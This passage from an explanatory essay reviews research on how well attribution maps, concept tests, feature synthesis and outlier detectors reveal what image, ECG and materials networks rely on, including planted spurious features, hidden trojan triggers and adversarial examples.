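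Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the more realistic example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. Lighting could play a similar role in a photograph. If an attribution map highlights the skin around a mole, the network might be using a shortcut or correcting for dim light.

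Integrated gradients, Shapley values, LRP, LIME and plain gradients all give credit to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues see this as a reason to design methods that also use the statistical relations in the data. The existing Pattern approach compares a fitted linear model's output with each input feature separately, and it correctly rejects the suppressors in their simple examples. They object to what people infer from attribution maps, which can still describe the model accurately.

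### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some maps are poor descriptions of the model too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting near the output, and recomputed the maps after each step.

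Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes backward through a ReLU unit. Maps from a variant called Guided GradCAM also barely changed. Maps from plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map by weighting the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients.

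Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. On a photograph of a bird, the map still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had random weights. But when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs of the attributions into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. The outline survived because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape appears in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. The same applies to multiplying the gradient directly by the input, which is equivalent to ε-LRP in a ReLU network without added constants.

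In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits still looked like digits, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A map's plausible appearance is therefore very weak evidence that the map explains the score.

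*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how much the weight test reveals about a method in general, because it found that the outcome depends on the task. In a photograph of a single object, a trained network may use the object's edges, and a random network's map may outline the same edges even though that network hasn't learned to use them, so similar maps are hard to interpret. The paper's experiments instead used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks trained to identify one or the other. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did.

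Guided backpropagation can depend on what the network has learned, but not reliably. This offers little reassurance to someone who has a single map of a single mole, because the original test found the problem in photographs with one obvious object.

Results also vary with the type of data. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 methods on networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. When they randomized the weights, most maps no longer correlated with the originals. Maps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, still correlated somewhat, although plain gradients had passed the 2018 test.

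Arends and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' average accuracy was excellent for all nine diagnoses. Yet for most methods, the maps that the same method produced for different networks with the same diagnosis had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65. They interpret this as a weakness of the methods, but two equally accurate networks may use different parts of the heartbeat, in which case their maps should differ. Either way, one network's map is weak evidence of which part of the heartbeat indicates the disease.

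### An impossibility theorem

A map that changes when the network changes can still mislead users about how the score would respond to a different input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (*PNAS*, 2024) that maps from complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near the input. A method is linear if its map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

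Models with the same attribution map can respond differently to a change in input, even when the input is a single number, x. Suppose three models each give a score of 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 1. A complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in all three, because x is the only input. But the first model's score might climb steadily from 0 to 1 and keep climbing, the second's might reach 1 halfway and stay there, and the third's might rise to 1.5, then fall through 1 at x = 1. A slightly larger x would raise the first score, leave the second unchanged and lower the third.

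The same trouble can arise in each feature when there are many. If a model adds a separate term for every feature, a complete and linear method gives each feature the change in its own term from the baseline, but each term can still bend in any direction near the input. This is why the class of models has to be rich. If every model in the class were a straight line, the attribution would reveal the slope, as in the mole model.

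The theorem concerns rules for reading an attribution map, such as "if the attribution is positive, increasing the feature raises the score". Any such rule has two accuracy rates, one for cases where the correct answer is yes and one for cases where it is no. When each rate is measured in the worst case over the possible models, the two add up to at most one. Random guessing reaches this limit without using the map. For example, guessing yes 70% of the time gives rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

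Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to the search for spurious features. In the mole model, a map can hide how much the score depends on a ruler. Suppose one version of the model adds 2.5 for a lesion and 2.5 for a ruler, while another returns 5 if both are present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, integrated gradients and Shapley values give 2.5 to each feature in both versions. But removing the ruler lowers the first version's score by 2.5 and the second's by 5.

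The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a general guarantee, so users of integrated gradients or SHAP can't infer local behavior from the map without knowing something more about the model. It does not imply that the map of a particular trained network is misleading, since training may favor functions with fewer awkward bends. It also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as plain gradients. These give the correct response to a tiny change but can be badly wrong about a larger one, as with the network that goes flat at x = 1.

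Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. If a doctor wants to know whether a photograph would still get a high score without the ruler, an engineer can edit the ruler out and run the network again. To find out how often rulers turn harmless moles into false alarms in a clinic, the engineer can run a random sample of the clinic's photographs with and without a ruler and count such cases. About 400 pairs are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Winkler and colleagues tested scale bars in this way.

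More detailed questions need more queries, but the user can work out in advance how many a given accuracy requires.

### Checking a map by changing the input

Querying the network with changed inputs can also test a map. If the highlighted parts matter, changing them should affect the output more than changing other parts does. Arends and colleagues tested this on their electrocardiograms by replacing the most highly attributed data points, 1% at a time, with values interpolated from neighboring points plus some noise. After each step they measured how well the network still ranked patients with the diagnosis above those without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

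The networks started above 0.95. After 30% of the points were replaced, the value was about 0.50 when SmoothGrad was used to choose them, 0.65 with plain gradients and two other methods, and about 0.75 with most of the rest. With GradCAM it was still 0.92, so the network could perform well without most of what GradCAM had highlighted. SmoothGrad did best here even though its maps had kept some correlation after the weights were randomized. The two tests measure different properties, so success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other.

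Sundararajan and colleagues warned that altering an image may lower the score only because the network has never seen anything like the altered version. The choice of replacement values therefore matters as much as the choice of a baseline. A map that highlights a suppressor also passes this kind of test. Haufe and colleagues point out that scrambling the interference sensor in the earlier example would ruin the model's predictions, so a map that highlights the sensor would look faithful. It would be faithful to the model, even though the sensor has no connection with the disease.

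In materials science, researchers can change an input while keeping it physically realistic, then calculate what effect the change should have. *Validating Graph Neural Network Feature Attribution Through Local Perturbations* (Tenorio and Chapman, 2026) studies an alloy of cobalt, molybdenum, iron, nickel and copper. The network predicts the energy difference between the alloy and the separate phases it could break up into. It calculates this prediction as a sum of positive scores for atoms, bonds and angles, so the attributions are built into the network. Tenorio and Chapman deliberately overfitted it to a limited set of examples to see whether the attributions would still make physical sense.

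Swapping a high-scoring cobalt atom with a low-scoring iron atom in one structure, and with a low-scoring molybdenum atom in another, changed the scores most at the swapped positions. The score fell where cobalt was removed and rose where it was added. The changes faded to almost nothing within two or three shells of neighboring atoms. These results support the claim that the scores depend on local surroundings and not only on the alloy's overall composition.

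But part of this pattern follows from how the network is built. It connects only atoms within 3.5 ångströms of each other, roughly two shells of neighbors, so even a network with random weights might respond mostly near the swap. A randomization test like that of Adebayo and colleagues could show how much of the pattern comes from training.

The network's predictions for the swaps can also be compared with quantum-mechanical calculations. In the cobalt-rich structure, the predicted energy fell from 0.208 to 0.186 electronvolts per atom after the swap. The calculation gave 0.197 before and 0.198 after, so the true effect was close to zero. The network's error was small in absolute terms, but its predicted change of 0.022 was almost three times its average error on test data. The attributions had shifted in the expected places even though the predicted effect did not appear in the calculation.

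## Experiments that plant a spurious feature and test whether explanations find it

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is right when nobody knows which features a network uses. Researchers can get around this by planting a feature. They might add a small yellow square to every training photograph of one class, train a network, and check that adding the square to other photographs makes the network assign them to that class. If it does, they know the network uses the square, and a good explanation of those predictions should point to it.

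Ordinary test results rarely reveal a spurious feature. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so average accuracy stays high. LIME's inventors saw this problem in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages on the same two subjects, partly because it had learned from message headers and authors' names. A version trained without many of these clues classified 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages correctly.

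### Wolves in the snow

The same researchers planted a spurious feature in a much smaller experiment. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on them. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same photographs, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

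The change is large, but the conditions were favorable. The two mistakes were strong clues, and almost half of the students had the right idea before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so we can't tell how many students would have thought of snow anyway. Snow is also easy to recognize and name once a map highlights it.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

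Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested features that are harder to notice. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to tell apart ten breeds of dog. For each task, they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

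To check that a network had really learned to use a planted feature, they defined a spurious score. They took images that lacked the feature and that the network assigned to other classes, added the feature, and measured

spurious score = images that move to the planted class / all images tested

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding a tag switches 180 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class. Networks that use a feature moderately score between these limits, so the experiment covers only clear cases, which should be the easiest for an explanation to detect.

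They made attribution maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted feature, using a standard measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four methods.

| Task | Tag, network uses it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network uses it |
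|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The maps highlighted the tag nearly as much when the network did not use it as when it did. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the network that did not use the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71). A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the tag moved the score. The blur hardly showed up in the maps, although it changed the networks' predictions just as reliably as the tag.

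Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't divide the score among pixels. One of them, TCAV, measures how much a class score depends on a concept, which the user defines with a set of example images. TCAV trains a small classifier to separate the network's activations for these examples from its activations for other images, which gives a direction in activation space. It then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score.

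TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and raised no false alarms on normal networks, but it missed the blur. It also works only if the user thinks of testing the right concept. When Adebayo and colleagues looked only at the six parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. Users can avoid guessing by having a program cut the images into segments and test each one as a concept, but the program isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not help with the stripes or the blur.

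Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the prediction for a given test image. If a network relies on the tag and the test image has one, more of the top-ranked training images have tags too. But the user has to start with a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

Later concept-based methods can fail in other ways. *Hide and Seek* (2026) raises the share of training images with a planted shortcut from 0 to 100%, so the classifier relies less and less on the real contents of the image. An explanation should then assign those contents less importance. For one version of the PCBM method, tested on photographs of faces, their assigned importance tended to rise instead, with a correlation of −0.84. It was highest when every training image had the shortcut and the classifier did badly on images without it.

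### Checking a suspicion or finding something new

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, from 1 for "definitely not" ready for use to 5 for "definitely". About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a random group that the network might rely on spurious signals and told the others nothing about this. The participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one kind of explanation. Their median ratings were:

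| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV's results rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for someone who doesn't already know what to look for. The ratings suggest that explanations helped a little even without a warning, since people who had no warning gave the spurious network a 3 with any explanation and a 4 without one. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and those who saw influential training images also gave the normal network a 3.

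These results are compatible with the wolf experiment. An explanation can confirm a suspicion about a visible feature if the user applies the method to an input containing that feature and asks about the class associated with it. The students saw photographs with snow, along with a husky that the classifier had mistaken for a wolf. An engineer who receives a finished network with no hint about the spurious feature may never look at an X-ray with a tag.

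Somebody investigating an outlier score is in a better position than this engineer, because any spurious feature that caused the score is in that input, and the class to ask about is the one with the high score. The investigator still has to recognize the feature, however, and the maps can highlight a tag that had no effect. The investigator can easily check a tag by editing it out, which amounts to computing a spurious score for a single image, but has to think of sharpness as a possible cause before checking a blurred background.

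### Replacing the human reader with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations might contain the necessary information even if people can't see it. They also criticized the similarity measure. In a toy task, they created ideal heatmaps, which highlighted a planted stripe perfectly, and useless ones of pure noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 for agreement with the correct answer, but the noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for pairs of random images, so the scores seem to depend a lot on how researchers set up the measure.

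Their alternative was to train a classifier to tell from a network's explanations whether the network relied on a planted feature. For each feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The features were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image, and the tasks used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of the 200 networks and tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy in this test is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would score 0.5.

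On the first collection, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with integrated-gradients maps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training images. On the second, it was right at least 99% of the time with the maps alone, whichever feature was planted. It was this accurate even on images that lacked the feature and belonged to other classes, in which a person would see nothing suspicious. An ideal map, which shows only the parts that matter, would be the same for both kinds of network on these images. Learning a shortcut seems to leave small traces in how a network responds to images without it.

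This result shows that the maps contain some information about unknown features, but it doesn't yet give users a way to find those features. Each classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labeled, all trained on the same data and with the same planted feature as in the test. An engineer with one network and an unknown shortcut has no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues also did not show that a classifier trained on squares would recognize a network that relies on stripes.

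The classifier also outputs only yes or no. From a yes, the engineer could learn that the network relies on some shortcut, but not which one or whether it affected a particular outlier. The classifier may respond to any systematic difference between the two groups of networks, including side effects of how the researchers trained them. Cardozo and colleagues present the result as a reason to develop methods that make the hidden information visible.

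### One to three training images can be enough

In the experiments above, the planted feature was common in one class. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how rare such a feature can be and still affect a network. They used three standard small-image datasets, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images, and added a pattern to as few as one or as many as several thousand images of a target class.

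Their spurious score is instead the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, an increase from 0.05 to 0.16 counts, even if the predicted class stays the same. This condition is much weaker than the switch to another class that Adebayo and colleagues required, so the two scores are not comparable.

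By this measure, networks learned the planted pattern from one to three examples. When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, the score rose significantly between zero and three examples in all six combinations of image collection and target class. Small patterns in a corner generally had less effect than patterns spread over many pixels. This is a problem for anyone who relies on attribution maps, because spread-out patterns are also harder to spot on them.

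Accuracy on unaltered test images did little to reveal whether a network had learned the planted pattern. On the collection of animals and vehicles, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the networks, whether they had trained on no altered images or on a thousand. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to the test images, accuracy began to drop more clearly for networks trained on around 10 to 100 altered images. Some networks that had never seen the pattern in training were also less accurate when it appeared, so part of the drop comes from putting a strong pattern over an image.

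They also tried natural backgrounds, such as autumn scenery or water. They removed all images with a certain background from the training set, then put back ten that showed one kind of object, a tiny share of the tens of thousands of training images. In five of nine trials, this significantly increased the number of other objects with the same background that the network assigned to that class.

In one case from earlier research, a training set of faces contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background. A user who got an unexpectedly high score for another person would have little reason to suspect the background, and would have to find that one photograph in the training data to understand the score.

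Methods that trace predictions back to training images might help, but they seem to work best when the spurious feature is common. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that identifies influential regions within training images. In a test with a planted patch, more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch as it became more frequent in training. Yang and colleagues reduced the spurious feature's effect by adding noise to the training images or penalizing large weights, without losing much accuracy, but no method they tried removed the effect completely.

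### Recognizing a hidden trigger

All the explanations above need an input that contains the feature, or at least a concept to test, but feature synthesis needs neither. A program starts with random pixels, or with a network that generates images, and repeatedly changes the picture to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class. If the classifier has learned to label anything with a fork in it as a cicada, a picture changed to raise the cicada score may resemble a fork.

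Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by hiding 12 triggers (trojans) in a network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face; four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans or wood grain; and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. They altered one in 3,000 training images for each patch or style and relabeled about one in 1,500 for each object. Patches then worked at least 92% of the time and styles at least 82%, but objects only 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

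Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patch, an advantage users rarely have. Most of the methods located the patch little or no better than a simple edge detector did.

They then used nine synthesis methods, two of them new, to make pictures for each trigger. They asked 1,000 people, in ten groups of 100, which of eight options the pictures reminded them of. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time on average with pictures from the best single method and 49% of the time with pictures from all nine methods together, which was not a significant improvement.

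Results varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With the best method, 98 of 100 people recognized the fork and 99 recognized a sandwich, but only one recognized the jaguar style. No method was reliable for the styles. With all nine methods combined, people answered correctly between 4% and 12% of the time, no better than guessing.

Some pictures were misleading. A variant of the best method also made pictures for the fork, and only one person in 100 chose the right answer. Guessing would produce about 12 correct answers, so those pictures must have consistently reminded people of something else. A user who had only these pictures could have become confident of the wrong explanation, and could not have told from them which variant to believe.

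Real investigations are harder than this because investigators don't have eight options that include the right answer. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that networks tend to learn hidden triggers especially strongly, so accidental features may be more difficult to find. A follow-up, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), removed the options for four new triggers and let entrants use any method to identify them. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

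*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports a European Space Agency competition that extended the problem from images to time series. Participants had to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 forecasting networks. They also received a clean network and its training data to compare with the suspect networks, but a network already in use usually has no clean version.

### Artifacts that outlier detectors miss

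An anomaly detector used as a safeguard against unknown features only has to detect that an input is unusual, but whether it does can depend on something as incidental as color. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors and found that most were better at flagging an unfamiliar object when it looked like the part of the image that matters for the network's task, such as the lesion in a skin image. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

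The researchers labeled 11,355 images, mostly photographs of skin, by the color of the ink marks or color charts in them. They trained networks to classify lesions using only images without these objects, then tested how well each detector ranked images with ink or charts as more unusual than images without them. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random image with the object above a random one without it. Chance is 50%.

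Lesions are reddish, so red ink resembles them more than black ink does. The Mahalanobis score is a common detector that measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training images. Its AUROC was 31.5% higher with red ink than with black. Averaged over ink and charts, detectors that use the network's internal activations lost 7.1 percentage points when the object's color was unlike the lesion's. Detectors that rely mainly on the network's output lost only 1.5 points, although many of them were already weak.

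Photographs with red charts could differ from those with black or blue charts in other ways, such as where doctors took them, so Anthony and colleagues swapped the colors. They recolored red, orange and yellow charts black, and green, blue, black and gray charts the average color of a lesion. If something else in the photographs had caused the effect, the originally red group should still have been easier to detect. Instead, the group with lesion-colored charts was easier to detect for all 17 activation-based detectors in their main group, by about 4 points on average.

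An experiment with chest X-rays tested whether the effect depends on which image features the network has learned to use. The networks were trained to recognize an enlarged heart, which appears bright. When the researchers added small squares to the images, the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.3%. They then trained new networks on X-rays with the heart darkened. With these networks, the score detected dark squares better than bright ones, by 4.3%.

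The evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but the largest figures need some caution. Only 22 images had red ink and no other color, compared with 839 that had black ink alone. The activation-based detectors lost about 12 points on average with ink, but only about 2 with the color charts, which had hundreds of images in most colors. The result also depends on which layer of the network a detector uses. With the Mahalanobis score at some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Anthony and colleagues reported results from the best layer for each kind of object, but a user who doesn't know what to expect could not choose that layer.

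Objects that detectors miss can still make the networks less accurate at classifying lesions. Accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink than on ordinary images, and 9 points lower on images with black ink. So an image with a normal anomaly score may still contain something that could have distorted the diagnosis. Because detectors more easily flag objects that look like lesions, the artifacts in flagged images may be the ones a person is most likely to mistake for something medically interesting.

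The likely cause is that the training images already vary a lot in color, and a detector such as the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to differences in directions where the training data vary widely. A large change in color can therefore have little effect on the score. Varying the colors at random during training narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others. Removing the five directions in the activations that were most sensitive to the objects' color narrowed it more consistently, and removing directions found with color charts also helped with ink. But finding these directions required images of unfamiliar objects already labeled by color.

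## Experiments on patterns that networks see and people do not

In most experiments with planted features, people could see the tag, stripe or patch once they knew where to look. Networks also respond to patterns that people can't see at all, and some of these patterns help predict the right answer on new images.

### Adversarial examples and nonsense images

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that very small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, which Buckner retells, a change that people can't see led a network to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

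To make such an adversarial example, a computer calculates how the probability of some other class would change with each pixel. It shifts all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise this probability, then repeats the process while keeping the total change within a limit ε:

minimize L(x′, t) over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, t is the class the attacker wants, and the loss L falls as the network's probability for t rises.

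Small changes to each pixel can change a network's score a lot because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. According to Buckner, researchers first blamed the nonlinear parts of networks for adversarial examples, but later found that networks can be too linear on unusual inputs, so that small differences add up.

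Other researchers produced nonsense images that networks label with confidence. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) describes slanting lines that a network might label as a baseball, and an image resembling colored television static that it might label as an armadillo. The method also works with physical objects. Buckner mentions patterned glasses that made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

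Networks often misclassify adversarial examples made for another network, even when they have a different architecture or were trained on different images, and they often give the same wrong label. If these errors came only from noise that one network had memorized, a second network trained on other images should not share them.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbations change patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

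E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but small changes can reverse its correlation with the label.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues carried out an experiment in five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
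2. They changed each photograph slightly so that this network would assign it to the next class on the list. Cats became "deer" and dogs became "frogs".
3. They relabeled each photograph with its new class, although it still looked like the old one.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on only these photographs and labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

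Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. A network that had learned from the visible animals would give each test photograph the next class's label, calling a cat a deer, and get every one wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and gave only 16.2% the next class's label.

Only the perturbations connected the images in the training set to their labels. A photograph of a bird labeled "cat" could teach the network to recognize ordinary cats only if the perturbation contained a pattern that ordinary photographs of cats also contain. So the perturbations contained information that helps predict what ordinary photographs show.

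As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a network trained to resist them (a "robust" network). A new network trained on these images classified 5.8% of the test photographs correctly and labeled 65.5% as the next class. It had learned from the visible animals, as expected when the perturbations contain little useful information.

When the researchers chose the new classes at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. On a collection of larger photographs in nine classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the next class. These figures are harder to compare with chance because dogs make up 118 of the 203 kinds of animal in that collection.

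They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They took an unrelated photograph and changed it until the last internal layer of a robust network responded to it much as it did to the original training image. An ordinary network trained on such images classified 85.4% of normal test photographs correctly, and 48.2% under attacks that reduced a normally trained network to 4.5%. This means that the training data, as well as the network's design, affects how easily an attacker can fool the network.

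Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Therefore, an analyst who finds no recognizable reason for an outlier score can't conclude that the score has no basis in the data.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied to each.

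The perturbations might also have slightly altered ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier using only features that small changes provably can't reverse. With random new classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the normal test photographs, so ordinary features could account for a good part of the 63.3%. With the next-class labels, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7%.

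*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) questioned whether the perturbations were necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. In another experiment, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

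Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which a network trained on another's outputs picks up what the other has learned. A wrong label contains information about the network that produced it. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but argue that it supports their case. A network might label a horse on grass a frog because green backgrounds are common in photographs of frogs, and a second network could learn the link between green backgrounds and frogs from that error. The second network does well on normal photographs only if the link also holds in them.

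In the most informative challenge, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These perturbations worked on the first network 99.3% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time. Perturbations made by the standard method transferred 82.5% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment. With standard perturbations, the new network classified 33.2% of test photographs correctly and labeled 27.3% as the next class. With his own perturbations, it classified only 2.8% correctly and labeled 70.8% as the next class. His perturbations had changed one network's output without adding anything useful for recognizing the new class.

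Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some do and others do not, and which kind a search finds depends on the search method. Even the standard result varies with the method. When Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, standard perturbations gave 23.7% correct answers and 40.4% next-class labels, so the visible animals had more influence than the perturbations.

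Nakkiran's result suggests investigating an outlier score by running a few independently trained networks on the same input. If only one gives an extreme score, a quirk of that network becomes more likely. If they all do, the pattern is more likely to be in the data, although it could still be a spurious feature such as a ruler.

### Two ways to build a non-robust feature

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in linear models that separate trucks from frogs. A linear feature's usefulness under attack is its ordinary correlation with the label minus a penalty that grows with the attack size ε and with the feature's sensitivity to small changes. None of the basic features he examined was both useful and highly sensitive, but he constructed such features in two ways, which he called ensembles and containments.

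An ensemble combines many weak features. Suppose that each of 400 independent measurements averages +0.1 for a truck and −0.1 for a frog, with random variation of standard deviation one. The sign of a single measurement gives the right answer 54% of the time, while the sign of their sum gives it 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.2 toward the wrong answer, the sum is right 2.3% of the time. A person looking at one measurement would not notice the pattern or the attack, because both are small compared with the random variation.

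A containment mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose a network adds the output of a ruler detector to that of a very sensitive detector for a faint pixel pattern that almost never occurs in natural photographs. On normal photographs, the sum predicts cancer as well as the ruler detector alone. An attacker can reverse the prediction by adding the faint pattern, which has nothing to do with cancer.

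Both constructions meet the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although only the ensemble is what Ilyas and colleagues meant. They acknowledge this flaw in the definition but point out that containments can't explain their main result, because a perturbation would reverse only the useless part of a containment. The new network would then connect the useful part with the wrong label and do badly on the test photographs.

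*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, a strange-looking perturbation may be a faint or distorted version of a pattern people would recognize if it were clearer.

### When a few pixels are enough

A network can also label an input confidently for reasons people can't recognize when nobody has added anything to the input. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) took complete photographs and repeatedly masked the pixel that the network's confidence depended on least. They stopped before its confidence in the original label fell below 99%. On the collection of animals and vehicles, less than 5% of the pixels remained on average, or about 50 of 1,024.

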